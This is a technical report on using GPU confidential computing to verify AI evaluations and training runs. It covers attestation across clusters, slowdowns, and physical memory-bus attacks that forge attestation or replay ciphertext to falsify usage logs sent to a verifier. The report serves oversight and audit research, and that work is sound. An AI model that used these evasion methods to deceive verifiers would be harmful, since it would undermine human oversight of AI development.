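The material the pilot treated as confidential was public: GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and five rows of a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture. Each party got evidence that the TEE held the software both had approved. Trask and colleagues say they were testing the approval process rather than attestation. The pilot is therefore better evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint test than that the hardware would protect a valuable model.

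In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a second pilot, which used real secrets. It tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Both evaluations ran in TEEs with GPUs on Google Cloud.

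Isaac and colleagues say that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. Hiding the prompts matters because a company that has seen a test can train its model to pass it. Google both owned the model and operated the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the TEE to hide the prompts from the company that held the machines. An audit would rely on the TEE in the same way, though in this case Google had volunteered for the test.

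None of these uses verified a frontier training run, and there seems to be no public example of this being done. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists training on sensitive data as a use, but the aim there is to hide the data, not to prove to an outsider how the model was trained. Scale is also an obstacle, because a frontier run can use thousands of chips for months, while a protected unit covers eight GPUs on Blackwell servers and 72 on Rubin.

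### Will commercial demand pay for verification?

Gloria Z argues that commercial use of TEEs might make verification easier to introduce. Governments are unlikely to force AI companies to rebuild their systems for auditors quickly, but many companies already use TEEs because customers want privacy. An auditor could check a service in much the same way as a user's app does. If a company has already built such a service, verification means adding checks to a working system. Companies also have their own reasons to fix problems that would make verification harder, such as models too large for a single TEE.

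The demand seems real. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a three-way problem in which the owner of a model, the owner of the data and the operator of the machines don't trust each other, and all three may have money to spend on a solution. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 75% of organisations were adopting the technology, though 57% had pilots and just 18% used it in production. Attestation validation was a challenge for 84%, which is discouraging because validation is the part a verifier needs most. The Consortium exists to promote the technology, so its figures may be too high.

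A more basic problem is that customers pay for secrecy, but a verifier also needs evidence of what the chips did. Gloria Z suggests that an auditor could use a chip's performance counters to compare a company's declared work with what the chip did, but NVIDIA's confidential mode turns these counters off to protect customers' secrets. A company can also sell private AI on some of its servers and leave confidential mode off on the rest, which doesn't hurt its customers but is a problem for a verifier who wants to know about all the chips.

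Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against a government that can spend years taking chips apart. Apple's ledger and its use of several vendors show that a demanding buyer can get security well beyond the standard product. But Google, which held the machines, wanted the service to succeed, and a treaty verifier could not count on that kind of cooperation from the host.

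## Does the protection reach across many chips?

A frontier model doesn't fit on one GPU, so its developer needs a TEE that covers many GPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA can now encrypt the links between eight GPUs in a server, and says it can do the same across a rack of 72. Between servers, the customer's own software has to provide most of the protection, and there is little public evidence of how well this works.

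### Why one protected GPU is not enough

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with eight B200s, each with 183 GB of usable memory. One of the models they ran has 397 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 397 GB, so they need at least three GPUs. Training needs much more memory, because the system also stores gradients (how to adjust each weight) and running averages of past gradients. A common recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

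397 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.35 TB

Just holding the model in memory during training takes 35 B200s, or more than four full servers. Developers use thousands of GPUs so that the run finishes in months.

These GPUs exchange intermediate results constantly. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of every layer and add up their partial results as they go. In data parallelism, *N* groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model, work on different data, and then average their gradients:

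*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

The links need protection against both eavesdropping and tampering. An eavesdropper would see numbers computed from the prompts or the training data. An attacker who altered a single group's gradient would change the average, and therefore every copy of the model.

The table shows how far the protection goes on each link.

| Link | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
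|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Driver and GPU encrypt data through a staging buffer | Same as Hopper | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA; method not public |
| GPU to GPU in a server | No encryption | Encryption hardware in the link | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| GPU to GPU across a rack | Not supported | Announced for Grace-based racks | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Server to server | Customer's software has to encrypt | Same, and direct transfers don't work | NVIDIA has a "multi-node solution"; no details |

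### From CPU to GPU

On Hopper and Blackwell, data passing between the CPU and the GPU go through the staging buffer encrypted. This takes up processor time and forces NVIDIA's programmers to decide item by item what to encrypt. Gu and colleagues warn that the programmers may miss something. Their concern is realistic, since they found exposed queue pointers on the H100.

The proposed replacement, trusted I/O, would let the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. It combines three standards. SPDM, which the driver and GPU already use for their handshake, identifies the device. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves a virtual machine's protected environment. Intel calls its version TDX Connect and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. In outline, both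 work like this:

1. The host assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine and contacts a security manager inside the GPU.
2. A trusted component on the CPU's side checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it does, the GPU gets access to the private memory. On Intel's version, a marker bit on each encrypted packet identifies trusted traffic. The IOMMU, a part of the CPU that controls which memory each device can reach, blocks devices that the virtual machine has not accepted.

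The CPU and the GPU must both support this, and Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between the two chips must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs don't seem to use trusted I/O yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe trusted I/O in one place as an existing option for Blackwell and in another as something for the future. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more planned for later versions. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, which Gu and colleagues cite, Hopper and Blackwell could still only use staging buffers. In June 2026, TDISP was still not available on Asad and Grunseid's system, which had a newer kernel and driver.

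### From GPU to GPU in one server

GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In an eight-GPU Hopper server, every GPU connects to four NVSwitch chips, which route data from any GPU to any other.

Hopper's confidential mode originally allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single virtual machine. It encrypts the PCIe traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic in plaintext for speed.

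The hypervisor has no obvious way to read this traffic, because the virtual machine controls all the GPUs and switches. An attacker would probably have to tap the circuit board, a risk that matters much more under a treaty than in the cloud.

Software could encrypt the traffic between GPUs without special hardware. Gu and colleagues describe a scheme in which each pair of GPUs would share keys. The sender would encrypt its data and put it in a small unprotected part of GPU memory, and the receiver would copy and decrypt it into its protected region. With eight GPUs, 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2) would need keys, and every transfer would need encryption and an extra copy, on links that NVIDIA built for speed.

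Blackwell solves this with encryption hardware in NVLink itself, though the software came later. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed that encryption worked on eight-GPU B200 servers with driver 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software have since added the B300, in both single-GPU and multi-GPU setups.

Asad and Grunseid ran both training and inference on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink. They measured speed and assumed the feature was secure, so their results show that it works in practice but not that it would stop an attacker.

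Confidential mode also disables multicast, in which an NVSwitch copies one message to several GPUs. A plausible reason is that a switch can't usefully copy a message encrypted for a single recipient. Multicast speeds up operations in which every GPU needs the same result. Without it, programs have to use other methods, and Asad and Grunseid had to adapt one of these operations before it would run. The loss affects speed rather than security.

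### Across a rack

In NVIDIA's largest systems, NVLink connects 72 GPUs across a rack. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin version encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as well as all NVLink traffic. NVIDIA calls the rack a "unified security domain", but its product page doesn't explain three things a verifier would need to know: which components hold the keys, whether the switches ever handle plaintext, and how the 36 CPUs act as one trusted system.

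In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Blackwell racks with Grace CPUs, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Protection for these racks had seemed doubtful because Grace doesn't support confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud is also extending its support to machines with the GB300 version.

On the same day, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI developer rents entire servers and manages all the software on them. This may be how Grace racks qualify, since a developer with a whole server doesn't need a virtual machine to separate it from other customers. The report mentions hardware isolation, attestation and access controls, but not what would stop the cloud provider from reading the Grace CPU's memory. So the racks now have announced support, but it is still unclear whether they are a full TEE.

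Bare metal also gives the AI developer control of the machine and keeps the cloud provider out. In an audit, however, the developer is the prover, the party being checked. No separate virtual machine would confine the approved program, so the regulator would need measurements of everything the developer installed, from the firmware up.

### Between servers

Even a 72-GPU rack is a small part of a large data centre. NVIDIA is helping to plan one with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 racks. InfiniBand or Ethernet networks carry data between racks.

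Training clusters normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes memory without involving the CPU. With NVIDIA's version, GPUDirect RDMA, the card fetches data straight from GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this completely, so the data have to take a detour:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes them to the staging buffer.
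2. The virtual machine decrypts them in its private memory and encrypts them again for the network, typically with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.
3. The network card sends the ciphertext to the other server.
4. The receiving virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts them for its own GPU, which decrypts them into its protected region.

This can be secure. The card handles only ciphertext, so an operator who controls the cards and cables learns how much data the servers exchange and when, but not what the data are. However, each message is encrypted and decrypted three times. In training, gradients may have to cross the network at every step, so this could slow the whole run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on speed.

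TDISP could remove the detour if both the GPU and the network card supported it. The card could then join the protected environment and exchange data with the GPU directly. But the card would need its own root of trust and attestation, and a flaw in its firmware could expose the workload. PCIe encryption also ends at the card, so the card or the software would still have to encrypt the data before it went over the cable.

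A talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference held in June, covered NVIDIA's "multi-node solution" for clusters as part of the company's work on Rubin racks. The abstract doesn't specify whether the solution encrypts RDMA traffic, how many servers it can connect, or whether customers can use it yet.

### Attesting 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a verifier wants to check a cluster of 10,000 Hopper GPUs in eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA requires all the GPUs on a host to belong to the same virtual machine, so each server runs one virtual machine. In Protected PCIe mode, attestation also covers the switches.

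| Component | Calculation | Number to attest |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts, each with one confidential virtual machine | 10,000 / 8 | 1,250 |
| GPUs | 1,250 × 8 | 10,000 |
| NVSwitches | 1,250 × 4 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 16,250 |

Each GPU report has 64 measurement records, so the GPUs alone require 640,000 comparisons. A computer can do that quickly, but deciding what to do about failures is harder. If 99.9% of the components passed, about 16 would fail, and the verifier could not ignore them because one compromised server in a training run could leak its share of the weights or feed false gradients to the other 1,249.

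The count leaves out network cards, which don't need attestation as long as they handle only ciphertext. If trusted I/O brought them into the protected environment and each GPU had its own card, as is common in training servers, there would be 10,000 more components to check.

#### Tying the devices together

Valid reports from 16,250 components don't prove that they are working together, because some of the reports could come from idle servers in another building. Even a single server can involve several vendors. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested a virtual machine on Google Cloud with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, and used separate services from Intel and NVIDIA to check the two chips. Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU evidence helps only within one server.

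One solution would be to build the proof from the bottom up. Measured software in each virtual machine would check its own GPUs and switches. The virtual machines would then check each other's reports before they exchanged any data, and a coordinator, itself inside a TEE, would keep a roster of the servers that had passed. It could sign a single hash for the whole cluster:

*h*(cluster) = H( *e*₁ ‖ *e*₂ ‖ … ‖ *e*₁₂₅₀ )

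where each entry *e* contains a server's public key and a hash of its reports. The verifier could check one signature and then inspect as many of the entries as it liked. This would still depend on the software refusing connections from any server that isn't on the roster.

None of this is routine yet, even for one rack. The abstract of the CC Summit talk calls it a "challenge" to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as a unified system.

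#### Failures and replacements

A roster of GPUs from the first day of a training run soon goes out of date as failed GPUs are replaced. At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, a 10,000-GPU cluster would lose 500 GPUs a year, or about ten a week. Replacing one would interrupt its whole server, because all eight of the server's GPUs belong to the same virtual machine. The new GPU would need a new session with new keys, and the run would usually resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

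Each restart gives a dishonest operator a chance to swap in another model. To prevent this, the software could encrypt and sign every checkpoint, and the coordinator could record its hash and accept only that checkpoint when the run resumed. The coordinator would also need to record which server left the roster and which one replaced it.

According to NVIDIA, an NVLink rack can keep running at reduced bandwidth after losing one of its switch trays. By default, a GPU needs a reset when the operator moves it from one NVLink partition (a group of GPUs that can communicate) to another. It is unclear whether either behavior is the same in confidential mode. If a rack can lose a switch tray during a confidential job, the verifier has to decide in advance whether the original attestation would still count after the loss.

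#### Keeping versions aligned

Every server also needs compatible firmware. Protected PCIe requires at least driver 570, CUDA 12.8 and a particular VBIOS version. Gu and colleagues had an eight-GPU H100 server and one virtual machine with a new enough driver and CUDA version, but they could use only one GPU in confidential mode, probably because their VBIOS was too old.

Operators normally update a large cluster in stages. At 50 servers a day, updating 1,250 would take 25 days, during which the verifier would receive two sets of valid measurements. Rejecting the old set at once would force most of the cluster to stop, but accepting both for too long would let the operator keep some servers on firmware with a known flaw.

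Some measurements are also hard to predict. CENSUS could exactly match one of the registers that record a virtual machine's start-up, but found another harder to reproduce because its value depends on events during start-up. When a few servers out of 1,250 report an unexpected value, the verifier needs a way to tell harmless variation from tampering.

### What a production training cluster still lacks

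- **Working trusted I/O.** The CPU, the GPU, the network card, any PCIe switches and the software all have to support TDISP at the same time.
- **Fast, protected transfers between servers.** GPUs need to exchange data by RDMA in confidential mode, with encryption on the network cable as well as inside the server.
- **Documentation of rack-scale encryption.** NVIDIA would have to publish which components hold the NVLink keys and what protects CPU memory in Grace-based racks, in enough detail for outsiders to test both.
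- **A common format for cluster attestation.** It has to cover parts from several vendors and show which devices are connected to each other.
- **Rules for changes during a run.** The prover and the verifier need to agree on how to handle repairs, restarts and firmware updates before training begins.
- **A public test at scale.** Asad and Grunseid trained models with about 41 and 43 billion parameters on a single eight-GPU server. There seems to be no published test of confidential training across hundreds of servers, or of one that lasted long enough for hardware to fail and firmware to need updating.

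## How much does it slow AI workloads down?

The slowdown depends mostly on the software and on how often the chips communicate. On a single server with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, inference (running a trained model) loses about 1 to 3% of its speed when configured well, but can lose more than a third when configured poorly. Training loses roughly 10 to 30%.

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who used eight B200 GPUs with Intel CPUs. They ran each workload on the same machine, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs' confidential mode on and once in an ordinary virtual machine with it off. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) make similar comparisons on the B300, another Blackwell GPU. All three teams work for companies that sell confidential computing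 (Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and Phala, respectively), so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

All three teams found that the GPU does arithmetic at practically full speed, because the data in its memory are unencrypted. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed for large matrix multiplications. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU or between GPUs.

### The cost of each command

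Most commands the CPU sends to the GPU start one small program there. Asad and Grunseid found that a command took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, an overhead of about 12 microseconds. With eight GPUs in one virtual machine, the overhead rose to about 31 microseconds per command.

These delays add up because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can take hundreds of commands. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200 answered eight requests at once, using a popular serving program called vLLM. It produced 1,772 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 1,179 with it on. Each step generates one token for each of the eight requests, so the time per step was

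off: 8 / 1,772 ≈ 4.51 ms

on: 8 / 1,179 ≈ 6.79 ms

The difference is 2.28 milliseconds, which is what about 185 commands would add:

185 × 12.3 µs ≈ 2.28 ms

Asad and Grunseid worked backwards from the delay to get the 185 and don't report a separate count, so the match doesn't prove that commands cause the whole slowdown. Yin and Wang traced a similar slowdown in vLLM to small copies of data from the CPU to the GPU. In their test, 1,138 copies took about 1.39 milliseconds each instead of 0.03, which accounted for nearly all the lost time. Under either explanation, the software communicates between the CPU and GPU too often.

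Engineers can avoid most of the command cost by bundling. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs let a program record a sequence of commands once and then replay all of it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with an artificial workload of about 181 commands per step:

| How the CPU sends the commands | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41× |
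| All in one bundle | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04× |

Sending the commands one by one added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per command, so the 12 microseconds is better read as a minimum. Real serving programs also rarely bundle all their commands. For example, vLLM splits each step at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other), which leaves many separate commands.

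### The cost of links between GPUs

The second slowdown occurs when a model runs on several GPUs, because Blackwell encrypts the NVLink traffic between them. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 12% less bandwidth when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data, and 18% less when their compute cores did. They report a 10% loss for the operation that adds up results across GPUs, but their figures (156 GB/s instead of 185) give a loss of 16%.

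The slowdown is larger for small messages. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Encryption may not be the main cause, because Verma and Drean found a similar delay on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt NVLink. Each exchange took 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They suspect a fixed set-up delay in NVIDIA's closed firmware. If they are right, faster encryption hardware would not remove the delay, though NVIDIA might be able to reduce it with a firmware update.

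### What inference loses

| Inference test by Asad and Grunseid | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software, commands bundled | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, large model, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |

The unpatched case used SGLang, another common serving program. After every step, the GPU copies the new tokens to the CPU. Normally SGLang prepares the next step during this copy. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy, so the GPU sits idle between steps. With 64 requests at once, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

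The fix is to have a separate thread handle the copy so that the main program can continue. With this patch and a few others, Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown. However, they tested a 72-billion-parameter model, while the unpatched test used an 8-billion-parameter one, and fixed delays matter less with a larger model. But they report that on one GPU the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

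Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in vLLM by changing one setting, which stops the program from trying to overlap the copy with other work. Most of the remaining loss came from working without overlap, since the same setting slowed the unprotected machine by about as much.

The low multi-GPU figures also depend on long answers. Reading the prompt causes a burst of traffic between GPUs, while writing the answer causes much less per step. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers from 2,048 tokens to 256, the loss rose from about 1% to 14%. An evaluator who asks a model thousands of short-answer questions should therefore expect a bigger slowdown than those low figures.

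### Why the way a model is split matters

Confidential mode slows tensor parallelism substantially because the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer, and the link between them adds overhead each time. Asad and Grunseid halved the throughput loss by splitting a model across four GPUs instead of eight, and still got 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern with a different model and unpatched software. When they ran one request at a time, a four-way split kept 59% of normal throughput and an eight-way split kept 46%.

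Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Developers can place whole experts on different GPUs and have each GPU compute attention for its own requests, so the GPUs no longer have to combine attention results.

| Length of prompt (tokens) | Loss with attention layers split across GPUs | Loss with attention layers kept whole |
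|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| About 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| About 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| About 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

A longer prompt means more encrypted traffic in the first arrangement but mostly more arithmetic in the second, and arithmetic is not slowed down. The two columns come from different models on different numbers of GPUs, so the opposite trends are more informative than the gap in any one row.

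If a developer objects that confidential mode makes its service too slow, a verifier can respond that the developer may be able to rearrange the model instead of buying more chips.

### Do other measurements agree?

When NVIDIA tested a B300 server with patched software and a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%. Its headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the best of these results. NVIDIA also ran the test without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up communication between GPUs, which may make the slowdown look smaller.

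| Source | Hardware | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to 8 B200s | 1–3% lost if well configured, 34–39% in one unpatched setup | Steps take 11–13% longer |
| Verma and Drean | Up to 8 B300s | Time per token up by 1% to over 100% | 21–30% of throughput lost |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 1–28% of throughput lost | Not tested |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% of throughput lost | Not tested |

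The sources agree that good software can keep the slowdown small for inference, but they agree less about training. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode lengthened training steps from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for a 41-billion-parameter model, and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds for a mixture-of-experts model. They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs. When they switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the slowdown on the 41-billion-parameter model rose from 13% to 24%. They say this is because faster arithmetic shortens each step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. However, their 8-bit steps were longer than the 16-bit ones even without confidential mode.

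Verma and Drean fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing 70-billion-parameter model. Throughput fell by 21% when they updated all the weights and by 30% with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. LoRA involves less arithmetic per step, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Training a frontier model from scratch involves a lot of arithmetic per step, which is a reason to expect a slowdown closer to the lower figures on each server. But Verma and Drean ran each setting only once, and the two teams used different training software, so the range is still wide.

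### Older results on Hopper

Early measurements on Hopper GPUs suggested that confidential computing slows AI workloads less than it now appears to. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that single GPUs lost less than 9% of throughput on average, and almost nothing when an H100 ran a 70-billion-parameter model. That model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, though, and when each token takes 400 milliseconds, a few more milliseconds barely affect throughput. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8% on H100. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports an added delay of under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs.

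A newer test on the H100 showed a larger slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Throughput fell by 15% and 17%, and the first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. The team works for Mozilla's Anonym and doesn't appear to sell confidential cloud services.

One plausible reason for the difference is that serving software now relies on copying data while other work runs, which confidential mode prevents. Faster chips also lose proportionally more, because a fixed delay takes up nearly twice the share of the total time when a GPU finishes its arithmetic in half the time. Yin and Wang saw this when the same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300. Rubin is faster still, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted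 models" for it but gives no measurements.

### What this means for large training runs

If the single-server results carried over to a cluster, a training run that takes 90 days without protection would take about 102 days with a 13% increase in step time, or 114 days with a 21% loss of throughput. A developer might accept the delay under a treaty that also bound its rivals, but few would accept it voluntarily.

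The real slowdown could be much larger, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, where confidential mode blocks direct transfers from GPU memory to the network. For virtual machines with one confidential Hopper GPU each, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. They say encrypting the network traffic can add overhead of up to 90%.

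The gradients of a 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 GB at two bytes each. Sending them once would take about 2 seconds at 40 GB/s and 27 seconds at 3 GB/s, while Asad and Grunseid's whole training step took 15.8 seconds. Developers can reduce the delay by using several network connections or by sending gradients while the GPUs are still calculating. Even so, the network could easily slow training more than everything else combined.

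An older experiment shows how bad software encryption can get. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, emulated encrypted links between GPUs before NVIDIA had released suitable drivers. Training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. The number of cryptographic operations per step was

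4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of GPUs and *k* is how many times per step they combine gradients. For the worst-hit model, *k* was 142, so four GPUs needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. Sending fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown to about 3 times. Blackwell's encryption hardware makes these figures obsolete inside a server, but traffic between servers still depends on software.

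Asad and Grunseid also left out start-up and attestation. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up and adds no delay to later requests. Loading the model can take longer. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's default method, and 8.4 seconds with a method they designed for confidential mode. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters if it happens once in a 90-day run, but it would matter if every hardware failure forced a restart and new checks. How long it takes to attest thousands of GPUs at once is unknown.

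### Missing timers and profilers

Engineers normally find slow code with a profiler, a tool that records what the GPU does and for how long. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* rules out profiling in any confidential mode. NVIDIA also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, because precise timings can leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid report that one timing function can return negative values. This misleads autotuners, which time several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest. The patched software avoids the problem by reading a different clock.

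The less secure developer mode re-enables the performance counters that profilers need, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*. Asad and Grunseid used a debug mode to trace individual commands and excluded those runs from their speed results.

A verifier who wants usage data has the same problem and would have to rely largely on approved software inside the virtual machine, which can still log the time and count tokens or training steps. Electricity use is a poor substitute. In the unpatched SGLang test with 64 requests, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it was idle more often, but its output fell even further, so the energy per token rose by 29%. A verifier who inferred the GPU's output from its power draw would therefore overestimate it.

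## Can someone who holds the machine break it?

Yes, and on current server processors it is cheap. Three research projects in 2025 broke the memory protection of Intel and AMD CPUs with home-made devices, one of which cost less than 50 euros. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on the memory of a data-centre GPU. But the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, so an attacker can target the CPU instead.

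### Why equal data look equal

The CPU's memory modules are the easiest place to attack a server, because they sit in open sockets so that technicians can replace them. The processor encrypts what a TEE stores there. It calculates the ciphertext *C* from a key *K*, the data *M* and the physical address:

*C* = E( *K*, address, *M* )

Including the address in the encryption means the same data produce different ciphertexts at different addresses. But as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, identical data at the same address produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

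A toy example shows why it is risky. Suppose a program in a TEE has a secret of four digits, each from 0 to 3. It works through the secret one digit at a time, and at each step it writes a public value that depends on the digit to the same address. Someone watching the memory bus might see this:

| Step | Secret digit (hidden) | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A7 |
| 2 | 0 | 3C |
| 3 | 2 | A7 |
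| 4 | 3 | F1 |

The observer doesn't have the encryption key but can see that the ciphertext is the same at steps 1 and 3, and that steps 2 and 4 differ from those and from each other. That alone cuts the 256 possible secrets to 24 (4 × 3 × 2). If the observer also learns what each public value looks like when encrypted at that address, they can work out the whole secret. Real signing keys are far longer, but signing software often processes them similarly, in small pieces. Programmers usually make such software take the same time whatever the key is, which stops timing attacks but doesn't hide repeated ciphertext.

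Server memory encryption also lacks integrity and replay protection against physical attackers, so the processor can't detect that someone has altered a block or put back an old one. For example, approved software on a training server might keep a running total of GPU-hours for a verifier. An attacker could record the ciphertext when the total is 1,000 and put it back when the total reaches 9,000. The processor would decrypt it without an error, and the software would continue counting from 1,000. The verifier would then receive a correctly signed log that is 8,000 hours short, even though the attacker never had the signing key.

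Intel's earlier SGX for PCs was stricter. It changed the encryption on every write and detected replayed data. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, put its limit at 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports 1 TB. A simple way to vary the encryption is to keep an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, which for 1 TB means

(1 TB / 64 bytes) × 8 bytes = 125 GB

of counters. The counters need protection against replay too, so each access to memory requires further checks. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons according to *TEE Anchor*.

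NVIDIA uses a message counter to prevent repeated ciphertext on the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur call such repetition "unacceptable" because it could reveal something about the data to an attacker. Yet the CPU encrypts the same weights and prompts deterministically when they are in its memory, so ciphertext can repeat there.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail each used an interposer between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic. Battering RAM altered it so that two addresses led to the same physical memory, which let the attacker reach a TEE's data through the unprotected address.

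| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Systems broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Intel attestation key | Reading and writing protected memory | Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

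Battering RAM also shows the limits of software patches. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with colleagues in Birmingham, says that Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for the team's 2024 attack, BadRAM. Those fixes included a check for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM evaded that check, according to the review of earlier attacks in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

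TEE.fail matters most for AI because confidential GPUs need a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP, and newer servers use DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system, which the operator already controls. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed for WireTap at under 45 minutes and for TEE.fail at about 15. A news report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". The two TEE.fail figures may count different parts of the work, but either would fit into a routine maintenance visit.

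Earlier research estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and say hobbyists could do the same. The lower price changes little for a state, which could already afford the equipment. It matters more in a cloud or an audit, where the attacker could now be one technician acting alone.

On Intel, researchers recovered the key that certifies a server's report-signing keys. With it, they could certify their own keys and use them to sign a report about any software, on any computer, without a TEE running. The server they took it from was fully updated, and Intel's checks gave it the highest trust status. According to the Ritual review, they also forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification.

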